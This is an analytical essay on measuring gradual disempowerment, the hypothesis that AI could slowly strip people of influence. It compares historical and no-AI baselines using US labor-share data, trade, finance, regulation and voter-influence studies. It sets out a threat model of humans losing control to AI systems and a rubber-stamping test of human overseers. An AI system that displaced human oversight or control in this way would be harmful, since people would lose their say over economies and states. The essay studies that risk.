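# Measuring the Loss of Human Influence to AI: Comparison with the Past and with a Modelled World without AI

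## Human influence and the two baselines

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that AI could permanently remove human influence by replacing people step by step. Human influence here means the degree to which people's choices, work and consent shape what economies, cultures and states do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment* and contrasted it with the scenario AI safety researchers discuss more often, in which a powerful system seizes control abruptly.

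Measuring whether people have already lost influence to AI, and how much, requires an indicator, which is a quantity that tracks influence, and a baseline to compare its present value with. One possible baseline is the indicator's value at an earlier date. Another is an estimate of what its value would be today if AI had not arrived but globalization and the growth of finance and bureaucracy had continued. The two baselines can give different sizes of loss from the same data, and sometimes only one shows a loss.

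### The hypothesis

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that large social systems, such as markets and governments, currently serve people fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, which Kulveit and colleagues call explicit alignment. The systems also depend on human labor and thought, and this dependence restrains them even without legislation. They call this restraint implicit alignment. For example, a government that needs its citizens as taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and more or less cooperative. An order to fire on a crowd fails if the soldiers refuse, even if the law allows it. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a large society without it.

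AI that does the work better or more cheaply removes a system's dependence on people. The deliberate controls then weaken too, because a consumer without a wage has little to spend and a state funded by taxes on automated firms has less to fear from its voters. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those results more effectively than human staff did. Losses of influence in one system also spread to the others, because money can buy influence over regulation, and favourable regulation can bring in more money. By the end of this process, people could no longer command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps not even enough to survive.

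Prosperity could hide much of this loss of influence. Suppose (the figures are invented) that people's share of all income fell from a half to a tenth while total income grew tenfold. Their income would have doubled and few would complain, yet they would direct a much smaller part of the economy's activity. In *Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects* (2025), Raymond Douglas, a co-author of the paper, listed among the most prominent replies the optimistic view that total prosperity will grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. Measuring people's income rather than their share of total income favours the optimists in this case, even before anyone chooses a baseline.

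### The proposed indicators and an objection to them

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues want measures in addition to the labor share, the part of an economy's income that workers receive as wages and benefits. They propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount of money that AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth is divided between industries that rely on AI and industries that rely on people. For culture, they suggest the proportion of widely consumed content that AI produces, how common and deep relationships between people and AI are, and changes in how culture passes from person to person. For politics, they suggest the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand the law; AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and the security services; and how far democratic procedures still affect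 outcomes.

They concede that "we lack external reference points" for judging how well such systems serve people. No economy or culture is outside the process, so none can serve as a standard. People's own wishes are also hard to use as a standard because, as Douglas points out, the institutions around them largely shape what they want and vote for. A few months after the paper, Douglas's list of open problems still included which indicators matter, how to measure and forecast them, and how to choose a representative set that allows for important things nobody can measure well.

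One attempt at such a set, the website *Tracking AI Influence*, collects measures of how much influence AI has over important functions of society. This is not quite the same as measuring how little influence people have. In the post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, David Krueger, another of the paper's co-authors, objects that many of the proposed measures do not separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone has AI write all their code, a measure of adoption is at its maximum, but they may be getting more of what they want than ever before.

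Krueger would therefore add other kinds of evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular trade, or their own reports of whether they feel disempowered. Formal measures of power, which rate an agent's ability to reach many different goals, might also help, but they can mislead. For example, someone given a remote control for the universe gains little if they don't know what the buttons do. Being able to predict the results of one's actions matters too. An artist who can realize a particular vision for a piece has a kind of influence over it that is mostly missing when someone prompts an image generator and picks from the results.

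The most concrete of these suggestions is a test for rubber-stamping. A tester sends a human overseer cases that the overseer ought to flag, and counts how many the overseer misses. One reader replied that the test would mainly catch failures that testers expect, and would miss institutional ones, such as an office that sees a problem and does nothing for fear of liability. The count also needs a baseline, because inspectors and loan officers approved things without proper checks long before they had AI recommendations. A reviewer who misses three of ten planted errors has lost influence to AI only if reviewers without AI would have missed fewer.

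Krueger's objection is about whether an indicator tracks human influence at all. Even with a good indicator, researchers would still have to decide how much of its change to attribute to AI.

### The two baselines in symbols

Let Y be an indicator that rises when human influence rises. Let t₀ be some earlier date and t the present. Then:

- Y(t₀) is the value the indicator had at the earlier date. This is the historical baseline.
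- Y(t) is the value observers record today.
- Y₀(t) is the value the indicator would have today if AI had not arrived. An estimate of it is a no-AI baseline.

(The zero on the t marks a date, and the zero on the Y marks the absence of AI.)

The historical loss is Y(t₀) − Y(t). Subtracting Y₀(t) and adding it back changes nothing, so

Y(t₀) − Y(t) = [Y(t₀) − Y₀(t)] + [Y₀(t) − Y(t)]

Y(t₀) − Y₀(t) is the background drift, the change that would have happened without AI. Y₀(t) − Y(t) is the AI effect, the gap between the no-AI baseline and the observed value. Historical loss is the sum of the two. Because Y₀(t) cancels in the sum, this equation holds for any value of Y₀(t) and cannot be used to judge whether a particular estimate of it is good.

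In a hypothetical example, an index of human influence falls from 100 at the earlier date to 85 now, and a model estimates that it would be 90 now without AI. The historical loss is 15 points, of which 10 are background drift and 5 are the AI effect. Attributing all 15 points to AI would overstate its effect by a factor of three.

A comparison with the past can also understate AI's effect. Suppose the index stays at 100 but would have risen to 108 without AI, say because wider schooling and new voting rights were giving people more influence. The comparison shows no loss, although AI has lowered the index by 8 points. The table adds a third case, in which AI slows a decline that other forces are causing.

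| Case | Y(t₀) | Y(t) | Y₀(t) | Historical loss | Background drift | AI effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI adds to a decline | 100 | 85 | 90 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| AI masks a rise | 100 | 100 | 108 | 0 | −8 | 8 |
| AI slows a decline | 100 | 85 | 80 | 15 | 20 | −5 |

The top and bottom rows have the same observed figures, but their estimates of the world without AI differ by 10 points. That difference alone changes AI from a cause of the loss to a partial remedy for it. Any error in the estimate changes the AI effect by the same number of points and the drift by the opposite amount. If the true value in the top row were 93 instead of 90, the AI effect would be 8 and the drift 7, and the sum would still be 15.

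The choice of starting date, by contrast, changes the historical loss and the drift but not the AI effect, provided the estimate of Y₀(t) stays the same. If t₀ is moved back to a year when the index stood at 110, the historical loss in the top row becomes 25 and the drift 20, while the AI effect is still 5. A political index with its baseline in 1700 would probably show a large gain instead of a loss, because ordinary people had almost no control over their governments for most of history. A value of 100 does not mean full control. In a liberal democracy today, a majority of citizens cannot reliably get a particular data center switched off, because laws and procedures protect its owner, and that limit on their influence has little to do with AI.

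Y(t₀) − Y₀(t) measures drift without AI only if t₀ comes before AI had any effect on the indicator. Suppose AI had already lowered the index by 2 points at t₀, so that it would have stood at 102 without AI. The drift without AI is then 12 points, from 102 to 90, but the identity gives 10. The AI effect of 5 points is still correct as a total, but 2 of those points were lost before the period began.

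The date when AI's effects began is debatable. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors written about a year after it, notes that a person could argue the process is already under way through advertising, corporate media and money in politics, and that even "stupid AI" can drive it. The post concludes that this makes it "a bit unclear how far back to go."

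### A value nobody can observe

The past baseline, Y(t₀), was recorded or at least could have been, but nobody can ever observe Y₀(t), the present without AI, because AI did arrive. Every figure for Y₀(t) therefore comes from a model or from a comparison with some place or group that AI has supposedly not reached.

Comparison with a no-AI baseline is sometimes feasible for small units. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, distinguishes the situational disempowerment of individual users from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. To connect the two, it gives the hypothetical example of teams of people and AI whose output expresses values that differ systematically from those of human-only teams, but which outcompete those teams because they are more efficient. The human-only teams are the no-AI baseline, and researchers can observe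 them as long as some exist, but a whole society has no AI-free counterpart.

Even for one person, though, it takes some care to say what the baseline is. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a mathematical model of somebody who takes advice from an AI, which the model treats as an oracle. Its index of disempowerment at time t, in slightly simplified notation, is

Dis(t) = V_alone(x₀) − E[V(t)]

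V_alone(x₀) is the value that the person, as they were at the start, could have attained without the oracle. E[V(t)] is the expected value of what the person does from time t onward while the oracle keeps advising them, judged by the goals they had at the start. The baseline therefore combines two comparisons, one with the person at an earlier time and one with the person unassisted. These are equivalent only if the person would have stayed much the same without the oracle, meaning there is no background drift.

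The paper acknowledges a related limitation. The index always compares the person with their initial self, even as their unassisted skill decays through disuse. A driver who has followed spoken directions for ten years cannot get back to the baseline by switching them off. Y₀(t) is the value in a world where AI never arrived, which differs from what people could do if AI vanished tomorrow.

### Where the baselines disagree

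For some of the proposed indicators, the two baselines are the same. The AI-made share of content was zero before AI and would be zero without it. Expressed as the human-made share, so that higher means more human influence, the indicator is 100 percent on both baselines. If it is 70 percent today, the historical loss and the AI effect are both 30 points, and the drift is zero. The baselines also match for money that AI systems spend without supervision, apart from disputes over definitions, since trading firms were letting software place orders long before ChatGPT came out in 2022. These indicators don't require a model of the world without AI, but they are the most exposed to Krueger's objection, because a 30-point fall in the human-made share of content may or may not mean that people have less say over their culture.

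The dispute over baselines concerns indicators that forces other than AI also affect. Legislatures can write longer and more complicated laws without AI, elections can lose influence over policy for unrelated reasons, and wealth constantly shifts between industries. The labor share is another such indicator, and most of its long statistical record comes from before AI could have affected wages. These indicators measure human influence more directly than a count of AI-written articles does, and each requires an estimate of Y₀(t).

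## Comparing with the past: the US labor share

The labor share has a longer record than any other indicator that Kulveit and colleagues discuss. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the most widely quoted version. Its *Labor share of output has declined since 1947* (2017) defines the labor share as the compensation workers earn in a period divided by economic output in that period. If a bakery adds $100 of value in a day and its staff earn $60 of that, its labor share is 60 percent. The other $40 goes to what economists call capital, as profits, dividends, rent and interest.

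### Income and leverage

Most people influence what the economy produces by spending their wages. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and that consumers have money mainly because they can do useful work. A lower labor share means workers' spending directs less of what the economy produces.

Being needed also gives workers leverage. They can strike, or refuse to work in an industry they think harmful, but this hurts an employer only if it can't replace them with anyone or anything else. Leverage is hard to observe directly, but it affects how much pay workers can bargain for. Axios, in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, describes the labor share as a barometer of whether labor or capital has the upper hand.

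One problem with this reading is that capital owners are people too. If the labor share falls from 60 to 55 percent and shareholders collect the difference, the income still goes to people, including workers with pension funds. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could live on capital ownership, government redistribution or a universal basic income while the labor share fell toward zero. But these people would have much less leverage. A factory doesn't stop when a shareholder stops cooperating, and the shareholder's claim on its profits lasts only as long as courts and police uphold it. The labor share is therefore a better sign of how much the economy needs people than of how much people can buy.

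The labor share also doesn't measure who makes decisions. It counts the wages of a warehouse worker who follows an app's instructions all day as labor compensation, along with a chief executive's salary. The share can also fall while workers' real pay rises. In 2025, hourly compensation in US businesses outside farming rose 1.6 percent after inflation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The share still fell slightly, because output prices rose 2.4 percent while labor costs per unit of output rose 2.2 percent.

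In the short run, the labor share can move in the opposite direction from workers' influence. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog Liberty Street Economics, notes that the share typically rises during recessions. But workers who fear for their jobs have little leverage then.

### "Around 60%" for a century

Kulveit and colleagues write that the share of US GDP that pays for labor has stayed "remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century." The economist Nicholas Kaldor listed the same stability among his "stylized facts" of economic growth in 1961. If this were true, it would settle much of the dispute over baselines, because an indicator that stayed flat through electrification, a world war and the spread of computers would probably have stayed flat without AI too. Background drift would be close to zero, and the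 historical baseline could also serve as the no-AI baseline.

The series they cite supports only part of the claim. It is *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, from the Penn World Table, a database of national accounts from the University of Groningen and the University of California, Davis. It starts in 1950, so it cannot cover a century. From 1950 to 2021 the US share stayed between 58.6 and 64.9 percent, which is fair to describe as around 60. But the low values are recent. The share never fell below 60 percent before 2009, and since then it has been above 60 only in 2020. It was lowest in 2023, the last year in the series, at 56.8 percent.

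Other accounts place the turning point in about the same years. The New York Fed economists write that the labor share stayed around 63 percent through the late 20th century and began a sustained decline in the early 2000s. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve official Barr said the share began to fall in 2001, after decades of being between 60 and 65 percent.

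Official figures for the years before 1950 use a narrower measure. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Shares of gross domestic income* gives employees' compensation as a percentage of all income from domestic production. It was 49.5 percent in 1929 and between 50 and 53 percent from 1930 to 1942. These figures are far below 60 percent largely because they leave out the earnings of the self-employed, who were then a big part of the workforce. The share may have been near 60 percent on a broader measure, but this series is too narrow to confirm that.

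So the claim that the labor share is stable is roughly right for the second half of the 20th century but wrong for the years since. The later years are the ones that matter for a comparison with today, and AI can have had little effect on wages in most of them.

### Two official figures for 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the labor share at 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since its quarterly series began in 1947. The bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* index fell another 0.7 percent in the third quarter, which implies a share of about 52.4 percent.

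The figure is lower in the national accounts, where employees' compensation was 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

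The gap of about three points arises partly because the two measures treat the self-employed differently. When a plumber owns the business, part of the plumber's income comes from work and part is a return on the van and tools, but no record separates them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the plumber earns the same hourly compensation as employees in the same sector and counts that amount as labor income. The national-accounts figure counts only employees' compensation, so none of the plumber's income is in labor's share.

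The two figures also cover different parts of the economy. The Bureau's measure covers nonfarm businesses, which produced about 76 percent of GDP in 2025, and leaves out farms, general government, nonprofit institutions and households. The household sector includes the rent that statisticians impute to people who live in their own homes. This rent involves almost no wages, so leaving out the sector raises the labor share. Leaving out government lowers the share, because most of government's measured output is pay.

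Either figure is usable as long as the baseline comes from the same series. Comparing the Penn World Table's 1950–1999 average of 62.5 percent with the 49.6 percent in the national accounts would give a loss of almost 13 points, much of it due to the change of definition.

### How much the start date matters

The table shows the loss from four baselines, all calculated from one annual series, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, which covers 1987 to 2024. Its levels are several points higher than those of the quarterly series, so only differences within the annual series are meaningful here. The late-20th-century average covers 1987 to 1999.

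| Baseline | Labor share at baseline (%) | Labor share in 2024 (%) | Historical loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1987–1999 | 67.2 | 58.3 | 8.9 |
| 2000 | 67.7 | 58.3 | 9.4 |
| 2019 | 61.2 | 58.3 | 2.9 |
| 2022 | 58.9 | 58.3 | 0.6 |

The labor share fell by 9.4 points after 2000, and 8.8 points of that loss had occurred by 2022. The loss since 2000 is therefore more than 15 times the loss since 2022, and there are reasonable arguments for starting from either year. The long decline began just after 2000, and ChatGPT came out late in 2022. A case can also be made for 2019, the last year before the pandemic, or for 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. From 2023 to 2024, the share rose by 0.2 points from 58.1 percent.

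Single years are also noisy. The share was 69.1 percent in 1992 and 65.9 percent in 1995, so the loss by 2024 is 10.8 points measured from 1992 but 7.6 points measured from 1995. That difference is larger than the change in the share between 2019 and 2024. Averaging over a longer period removes most of the noise, but the result then depends on the period chosen. In the Penn World Table, the average for 1950–1999 is a full point higher than the average for 1987–1999.

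The measured loss also depends on the end date. The quarterly *Nonfarm Business Sector* series fell 1.2 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and 1.6 percent over the following year. If the annual series has changed at the same rate since 2024, the loss since 2022 is now roughly 2 points instead of 0.6.

Comparing today's labor share in the national accounts with that of 1929 is misleading, because the measure excludes the self-employed, who were far more numerous then. The share was 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and 49.5 percent in 1929, which would imply that American workers have lost nothing in 97 years.

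The choice of measure can determine whether the labor share shows a loss at all, even between the same two dates. From 2000 to 2023, the share fell 6.9 points in the Penn World Table and 9.6 points in the Bureau's annual series. Dean Baker, of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, argues that there has been no downward trend since 1947. He divides labor income in the corporate sector by net value added, which is output minus the wear and tear on buildings and equipment. The result was 67.7 percent in 1947 and 67.8 percent in 2023.

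The net measure suits a dispute about how workers and owners divide what they could spend, but it seems less suitable for measuring human influence. Kulveit and colleagues worry about an economy that devotes most of its activity to running AI. Part of that activity would be replacing worn-out computers, which a net measure leaves out because it subtracts the replacement cost from output before calculating labor's share.

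### The case for a historical baseline

The main advantage of a historical baseline is that it comes from recorded data. Anyone can download the Bureau's series and check the table above in a few minutes. People who disagree about why the share fell can still agree that it was 67.7 percent in 2000, without having to model a 2024 without AI.

For some purposes, the cause of the loss may not matter much. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and firms serve people partly because they need them. If they are right, workers whom employers no longer need have lost that protection, whether a foreign factory or a chatbot replaced them. Someone who wants to know how close a society is to losing it altogether should look at the level of the indicator. Past levels give at least some idea of what was compatible with a functioning democracy.

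The recorded labor share is partly an estimate. Statisticians have to assume the pay of the self-employed, as the example of the plumber showed, and they revise old figures as better data come in. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947*, gave the share for the second quarter of 2025 as 54.6 percent. The Bureau published a share of 52.8 percent for the second quarter of 2026, which would mean a fall of 1.8 percentage points in a year. In the Bureau's current series, the share fell by only about 1 point (1.8 percent of its earlier value). Most of the difference comes from revisions.

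Longer comparisons carry the same risk. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, compares the 52.8 percent with 63.9 percent for early 2000, a figure from a page the Bureau published in 2017. Some of that 11.1-point drop may also come from revisions to the data. Taking both values from the same edition of the data, as the table does, avoids this problem.

### The case against

The main objection is that a loss measured against the past includes changes that would have happened without AI, as well as any AI effect. Economists have proposed several causes for the labor share's decline after 2000, including earlier technology, the rise of dominant "superstar" firms and higher markups. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that even the productivity gains behind the recent gap between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom.

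A single quarter is enough to show the problem. The labor share is total pay divided by the value of output, and it can be rearranged as

labor share = (hourly pay ÷ output per hour) ÷ price of output

The part in brackets is the labor cost of one unit of output. In the Bureau's first estimates for the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay was rising at an annual rate of 2.7 percent and output per hour at 1.4 percent, so labor cost per unit was rising at 1.3 percent. The price of output was rising at 7.0 percent, so the labor share was falling at an annual rate of about 5 percent. If prices had risen only as fast as labor cost per unit, the share would not have fallen.

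If AI had caused the drop by making workers more productive without raising their pay, output per hour should have grown much faster than 1.4 percent. Fortune describes the inflation of that spring and summer as oil-driven, so oil prices may explain most of the drop. AI may have added to the inflation, for example by raising demand for electricity and chips, but we can't tell from the two quarterly values of the share.

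The experts Rogelberg quoted in January 2026 also disagreed about what the recent figures meant. Raymond Robertson, a labor economist at Texas A&M, attributed the weakening labor share to automation. Economists at Morgan Stanley thought the accompanying rise in productivity might be cyclical, or left over from the pandemic, when companies learned to produce more with less. The fall in the share is compatible with both views.

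The opposite error, missing a rise that AI prevented, is harder to notice. The labor share rose from 58.1 to 58.3 percent between 2023 and 2024. If, for illustration, it would have risen to 59 percent without AI, then AI lowered it by 0.7 points, even though comparison with the past shows a gain. A rise of that kind is plausible, since before 2000 the share usually recovered late in an economic expansion.

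A later start date leaves less time for the labor share to drift for reasons unrelated to AI. A baseline of 2022 excludes the decline of the 2000s and the financial crisis, but still includes the aftermath of the pandemic and the inflation of 2026. A later start date also doesn't help detect a rise in the labor share that AI prevented.

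## Trends under way before AI: globalization, finance and bureaucracy

Globalization and the growth of finance and bureaucracy had been changing the economy and government for decades before ChatGPT came out. Any influence that people lost to these trends is background drift, which a no-AI baseline has to include. Building that baseline therefore requires estimating how large the loss was and whether it was still growing in 2022. The evidence is best for globalization, because economists have spent years debating why labor's share of income fell.

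### Imports and the labor share

When a US firm moves its sewing or assembly to a country with lower wages, its design office and most automated plants may stay in the US. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) describes two ways such offshoring could lower the US labor share. The remaining production uses more capital per worker, which lowers labor's share if firms can substitute capital for labor easily enough (an elasticity of substitution above one). Alternatively, imports may do the most damage in industries where pay is high relative to what workers produce, reducing labor's share there without any change in machinery.

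Elsby and colleagues measured each industry's import exposure as how much more it would have to produce if the United States made everything it imports. Across 59 industries, they compared the change in exposure from 1993 to 2010 with the change in payroll share. An industry's payroll share is the part of its output that goes to employees, excluding the self-employed. Payroll shares tended to fall most where import exposure rose most, by 0.87 points for each extra point of exposure. Average exposure rose by about 3.8 points, so this relationship could account for 3.3 of the 3.9 points that the national payroll share lost over about 25 years.

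That is most of the decline, but Elsby and colleagues warn against reading the link as causal. Import exposure explains only 22 percent of the differences between industries, and an industry struggling for other reasons may lose sales to imports as a result. The 3.9 points are also fewer than the 6.4-point fall in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' headline measure between 1948–1987 and 2010–2012. About a third of that larger fall is a measurement error that comes from how the Bureau estimates the pay of the self-employed, so it is neither drift nor an AI effect.

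Later researchers disagree even about whether trade raises or lowers the labor share. *Are your labor shares set in Beijing?*, which covers 1995 to 2014, found that labor shares fell faster from 2001 to 2007, while countries became more involved in international supply chains. It attributes the faster decline to countries supplying more of the inputs that other countries use in their exports, with an especially large effect from China. But Dreger, Fourne and Holtemoeller (2022) found that trade in value added raised the labor share in advanced countries and lowered it in emerging ones.

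Harrison (2024), in *Disentangling Various Explanations for the Declining Labor Share*, also mentions that David Autor and colleagues found, surprisingly, higher labor shares in US industries with more import competition. This was apparently because imports reduced value added by more than they reduced pay. In an invented example, a textile industry pays its workers $60 million out of $100 million of value added. If imports cut value added to $80 million and pay to $52 million, the labor share rises from 60 to 65 percent, although the workers have lost $8 million and probably much of their leverage.

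Harrison's own data come from millions of company records in France, Germany, Hungary, Sweden and South Korea between 1995 and 2019. US firms are left out because the database covers too few of them. Across the whole sample, a rise of ten percentage points in exports' share of revenue went with a labor share about two points lower. But while higher exports went with lower labor shares in Sweden, they went with higher ones in Hungary and South Korea. Harrison suggests that employers in lower-wage countries have fewer cheaper places to move to, which strengthens their workers' bargaining position. An estimate of drift from one country may therefore have the wrong sign for another.

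Even where offshoring takes leverage from American workers, it differs from automation because a factory that moves from Ohio to Guangdong still needs workers. Some of the influence Americans lose goes to people in China, so US figures overstate the worldwide loss of human influence. The gain in China may be modest, though. Elsby and colleagues point out that work that is labor-intensive by American standards can be capital-intensive by Chinese ones, so the labor share could fall in both countries.

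### Explanations that add up to too much

Globalization is one of many proposed explanations for the fall in labor's share of income. Grossman and Oberfield (2021) reviewed the research in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* and found that the declines explained by different studies easily add up to three or four times the actual fall.

A rival explanation is that capital goods such as computers became cheaper, which may have led firms to replace workers with machines. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated that the relative price of investment goods fell by about 25 percent, and that this explains about half of the global decline in the labor share. Their explanation requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one. They estimate it at 1.25, but most other researchers have found values below one. Capital goods were also getting cheaper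 from the 1950s to the 1970s, when the labor share was stable. Bazot and Guerreiro (2025), in *A decomposition of the labor share decline in the US business sector*, found that this kind of substitution had no long-term effect. They attribute most of the decline to machines taking over particular tasks and to owners capturing profits that firms used to share with workers.

Autor and colleagues emphasize "superstar" firms, large and productive companies that spend a smaller part of their revenue on wages. As these firms gain market share, the national labor share falls even if no firm changes how it pays. Kehrig and Vincent (2020), in *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline*, found a slightly different pattern in US manufacturing, where the labor share fell from 61 percent in 1967 to 41 percent in 2012 while the share at a typical plant rose by more than 3 points. Production did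 shift toward plants with low labor shares, but these were mostly plants whose labor share had fallen as they grew, not superstars outgrowing other plants.

Large firms may also have raised their markups, the amount by which price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit. In one set of estimates that Grossman and Oberfield discuss, the average US markup rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. The increase is much smaller if costs include marketing and management.

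Weaker unions are another plausible cause of the fall in the labor share. About a third of US private-sector workers belonged to a union at the peak in the 1950s, but only 6 percent did by 2019. Elsby and colleagues could not tell whether this decline had a large or small effect on the labor share, and their estimate fell to roughly zero when they accounted for imports. Their comparison between industries may miss part of the effect, because non-union firms sometimes matched union pay.

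Three estimates of what caused the fall in labor's share of income add up to more than the whole fall. Elsby and colleagues attribute 85 percent of it to imports, and Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute half to cheaper capital goods. Another study in Grossman and Oberfield's review attributes 59 percent of the US decline since 1980 to an aging workforce, because older workers change jobs less and so have less bargaining power. The total is 194 percent, but this is only a rough indication because the three studies measure the labor share differently.

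Grossman and Oberfield think many of these studies are counting the same underlying cause. Cheaper computing, for instance, lowers the price of capital goods, favors large firms and makes foreign suppliers easier to manage, which in turn weakens unions. Researchers trying to explain a decline may also neglect forces that pushed the labor share up. Comparisons between industries leave out economy-wide wage changes, which may offset the effect under study. To test whether studying one cause at a time inflates its apparent effect, Harrison analyzed four causes separately and then together. The estimates barely changed, so studying causes separately is probably not the main source of the overcounting.

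A no-AI baseline depends on which causes of the past decline would have continued, but it doesn't require an estimate of how much each contributed. If imports were the main cause, the decline should have stopped when import exposure stopped rising. If cheaper computing was the main cause, the decline might have continued, and it would be hard to separate from the effect of AI.

### Had the labor share stopped falling by 2022?

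Trade had stopped rising steadily well before ChatGPT was released. US imports were about 17 percent of GDP in 2008 and about 15 percent in 2022. *Are your labor shares set in Beijing?* reports no trend in either labor shares or involvement in supply chains from 2007 to 2014. Union membership was already so low that it could hardly keep falling at its earlier rate.

The labor share itself is harder to interpret because it did not fall steadily. It averaged 62.4 percent in the 1980s and 55.5 percent from 2020 to mid-2026, according to *Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (Scheid, 2026). According to a New York Fed analysis in Liberty Street Economics, it stabilized in the 2010s and then fell again after the pandemic, to 1.6 points below its earlier level. This last fall happened within industries, as it had after 2000 and 2007, and not because the economy had shifted toward industries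 that spend less on labor.

Scheid describes technological change, particularly AI, as a leading contributor to the decline since the pandemic. This explanation fits the first few years poorly, because about four-fifths of the fall between 2019 and 2024 in the Bureau's annual series had happened by 2022. AI could still have contributed to the further decline since 2024.

Experts also disagreed about where the labor share was heading. Elsby and colleagues expected it to keep falling if globalization continued. Grossman and Oberfield expected it to stabilize, partly because when labor or capital takes a rising share of costs, inventors have more reason to economize on it. The New York Fed economists found that the labor share's path after the pandemic resembled its path after the recessions before 2000, when it eventually recovered. It did not meaningfully recover after the recessions of 2001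 and 2008. Someone making a forecast in 2022 without considering AI could reasonably have predicted that the share would keep falling or that it would stop falling.

### Finance and automated trading

The growth of finance may have reduced most people's influence by giving banks, funds and traders more say over which firms expand and whom they employ. Robin Greenwood and David Scharfstein, in *The Growth of Finance* (2013), put the financial sector's share of US GDP at 2.8 percent in 1950, 4.9 percent in 1980 and 8.3 percent at its peak in 2006. They trace much of the growth after 1980 to asset management and lending to households. The share has not risen comparably since the financial crisis, so a no-AI baseline that extended the growth of 1980–2006 to the present would overstate any loss of influence to finance.

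Finance's share of GDP measures the sector's income, which is only loosely related to how much it controls. If a pension fund's managers double their fees, the share rises, but the managers make no more decisions than before. Mortgages also add to the sector's income, yet they may give families more choice about where to live.

Finance can also raise the labor share without most workers gaining, because bankers' salaries and bonuses count as labor income. Elsby and colleagues found that investment banking and the technology sectors, though a small part of the economy, accounted for about half of the rise and fall in the payroll share between 1998 and 2003. High earners in general have kept the total labor share from falling further. The labor share of the bottom 99 percent of taxpayers fell from just above 60 percent before the 1980s to about 50 percent by 2010.

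In finance, people had handed many decisions to software long before 2022. In high-frequency trading, programs place and cancel orders within fractions of a second. The US Securities and Exchange Commission wrote in 2010 that estimates typically put it at half or more of stock trading, and the Congressional Research Service put it at about 55 percent in 2016, so the proportion had leveled off by then. People wrote these programs and set their limits, but nobody approved the individual trades. Kulveit and colleagues list trading, with product recommendation and logistics, among the few areas where algorithms already made choices for people. If these programs count as AI, measurement has to start years before ChatGPT; otherwise, the no-AI baseline for automated decisions has to be well above zero.

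### Counting rules and administrators

Bureaucracy can take influence from people by moving decisions from elected representatives to officials, and by making rules so complicated that only specialists can use or contest them. The simplest measure of bureaucracy is the length of its regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the US government's regulations, had about 55,000 pages in 1970, 138,000 in 2000 and 186,000 around 2020. It nearly doubled in the 1970s but grew by only about an eighth in the 2010s, so by this measure bureaucracy was still growing in 2022, but more slowly.

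Page counts include definitions and tables, so researchers at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University instead count restrictive terms such as "shall" and "must". The number of these terms rose from about 400,000 in 1970 to more than a million by 2016.

Trends in the number of administrators differ between the federal government and the wider US workforce. The federal government has employed roughly two million civilians, excluding postal workers, since the late 1960s, even though the number of rules has grown greatly. Contractors and state employees do much of the additional work. In the US workforce as a whole, the management writers Gary Hamel and Michele Zanini estimate that the number of managers and administrators roughly doubled between the early 1980s and the mid-2010s, while other jobs grew by about two-fifths.

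None of these counts distinguishes rules that take influence away from rules that protect it. A requirement that an agency publish its plans and answer public comments adds pages, but it also gives people a way to object. A single sentence allowing the agency to ignore complaints would add almost nothing to the counts. The counts also omit how strictly officials enforce a rule and whether a citizen can get a decision reversed. They may be useful for tracking complexity, but converting them directly into points of lost influence would be a mistake.

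### Did voters have much influence to lose?

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure influence over government more directly in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favored a specific policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and those at the 90th percentile, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

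After accounting for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income people made almost no difference to policy, although they predicted it when taken alone. The views of the affluent still mattered a great deal. The government adopted a change about 18 percent of the time when only a fifth of affluent people supported it, and about 45 percent of the time when four-fifths did.

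The main criticism is that the middle class and the rich usually want the same thing. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, 2017) used the same data and found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. With so few cases, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

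Gilens and Page accept that ordinary people often get what they want, but say this happens because the affluent want the same things. If influence means that people's choices shape what the state does, then people who get their way only because the affluent agree with them have no influence. But because the two groups agree so often, it is hard to tell from these data whose views the government was responding to.

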